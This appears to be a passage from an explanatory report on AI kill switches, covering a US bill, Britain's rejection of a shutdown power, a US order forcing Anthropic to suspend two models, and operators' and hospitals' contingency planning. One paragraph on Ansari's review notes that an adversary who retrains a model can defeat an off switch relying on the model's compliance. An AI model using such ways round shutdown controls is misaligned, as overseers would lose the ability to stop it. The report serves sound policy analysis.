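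At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before then. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November and will control the House from January, so a new version could have a better chance of passing.

### Britain's rejection of a kill switch

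Members of both houses of the British Parliament tried to add a similar power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In the Commons, *Alex Sobel's amendment* would have allowed regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" in an AI emergency to shut down data centres or the AI systems those centres use or deploy. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers as a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

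The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September 2026. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot in *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). According to Axios, a powerful system also runs on many computers and has no single off switch.

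This argument is good for an attack from abroad but much weaker for a model that British hospitals or power companies have connected to their own systems, because blocking access in Britain could stop the harm there. The government hasn't ruled out every such power. A week earlier, Howse reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national-security risks. On 30 November, Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

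The refusal does not affect an organisation's ability to turn off its own assistant. The same government can, for example, close GOV.UK Chat from a settings page.

Sobel's wording could have blurred this distinction because it defined an AI system broadly enough to include many ordinary assistants. Under that definition, a minister could have ordered the shutdown of a local council's chatbot, but only in an emergency.

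### What a forced model shutdown would mean for an operator

The US government has already forced a company to disable AI models without relying on a kill-switch law. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to "abruptly" disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance. Its other models kept running. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

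Anthropic complied but objected that the evidence it was given concerned a narrow weakness and that other public models could do the same things. It supports government power to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

The order covered foreign nationals, but American customers lost access too, presumably because Anthropic couldn't reliably tell users' nationalities. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that account for users' nationality. A developer can cut off one group of users, or one data source, only if the software already records which users or data belong to it.

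An operator whose assistant ran on Fable 5 would have lost the assistant that evening, although nothing was wrong with the operator's own data or software. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't guarantee any warning. The supplier would have to tell operators and users about an order "to the extent practicable", and as soon as practicable after receiving it. The supplier would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force throughout, so even a mistaken one could last a week. The retailer that loses £10,000 for every hour without its assistant would then lose 168 × £10,000 = £1.68 million.

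Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Both powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

An operator can most obviously protect itself by keeping a second model ready to use. Another Anthropic model would have been enough in June, but would not help if an order covered the whole company or the cloud service that hosts it. A different supplier's model protects against more but needs extra testing. A model that the operator runs on its own servers is the hardest for a supplier to withdraw, but the operator has to maintain it.

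The backup has to do every job the first model did, including any screening of questions and checking of drafts. The two models may respond differently to the same instructions, so staff should run the usual test questions on the backup, including those with a source disabled. If the first model's supplier also provides the embedding model, the operator should keep a second index ready, built with a different embedding model.

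### What suppliers document about their own switches

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews what model suppliers say they can stop. It rates twenty ways of controlling deployed AI systems on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings are based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, saved in May 2026, and a less detailed survey of Amazon's Bedrock.

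One of the twenty is an off switch. Ansari defines it as documented procedures for limiting a customer's rate of use, suspending a customer, retiring a model version with notice, and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. It gets the top rating, "currently deployable".

The evidence behind that rating is weaker than the rating suggests. Anthropic documents steps ranging from slowing a customer's access to ending it, and Google has procedures for revoking access to certain models. Much of the rest concerns retiring old models with advance notice, which is nearly the opposite of an emergency stop. Ansari describes no supplier's procedure for shutting down a whole platform. The paper's summary table also lists two of the three main suppliers as having an off switch, while its text says all four suppliers have one in part.

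The top rating means only that a major supplier uses the underlying technology. Ansari separately judged each control against twelve kinds of adversary, combining four roles, such as user or developer, with three skill levels. The off switch was adequate against two, partly effective against five and inadequate against two, and the other three didn't apply. A highly skilled adversary who retrains the model can defeat an off switch that depends on the model complying, although one outside the model, such as a gateway, may be harder to defeat.

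A second person independently rated seven of the twenty controls and agreed exactly on five, with the other two one point apart. The agreement score, where 1 is perfect, is 0.74 when weighted but only 0.53 when unweighted, and Ansari warns against reading much into such a small sample. A larger limitation is that the study rates only documents, and Ansari didn't time a suspension or check that one works.

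These are also switches that suppliers can use on their customers. None of the twenty controls is a switch for turning off an operator's data source. The closest are rules on which tools an agent may use. All four suppliers offer these rules, and an operator could use them to block a connector.

### Hospitals

Some hospitals are planning for AI shutdowns although no law yet requires it. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health technology leaders now want an AI tool's kill switch designed before the tool launches.

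American health-privacy rules require hospitals to have a contingency plan for systems that hold electronic patient data, including procedures for working in an emergency. This gives hospitals a head start in planning for AI failures. But an AI tool can be harder to plan for than a records system that goes down, because the tool may keep producing plausible text after one of its sources has failed.

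Suppose a hospital uses an assistant to summarise patients' notes before appointments. If the assistant's link to the allergy list starts returning the wrong patient's data, the hospital needs to stop the summaries or remove allergies from them within minutes. Doctors then need to know that a missing allergy section doesn't mean the patient has no allergies, and where to find the list. If the hospital plans for this before launch, it can put the warning on doctors' screens and have them practise reading the allergy list directly. It can also refuse to buy a tool that has no suitable switch, which is much easier than replacing one that doctors already rely on.
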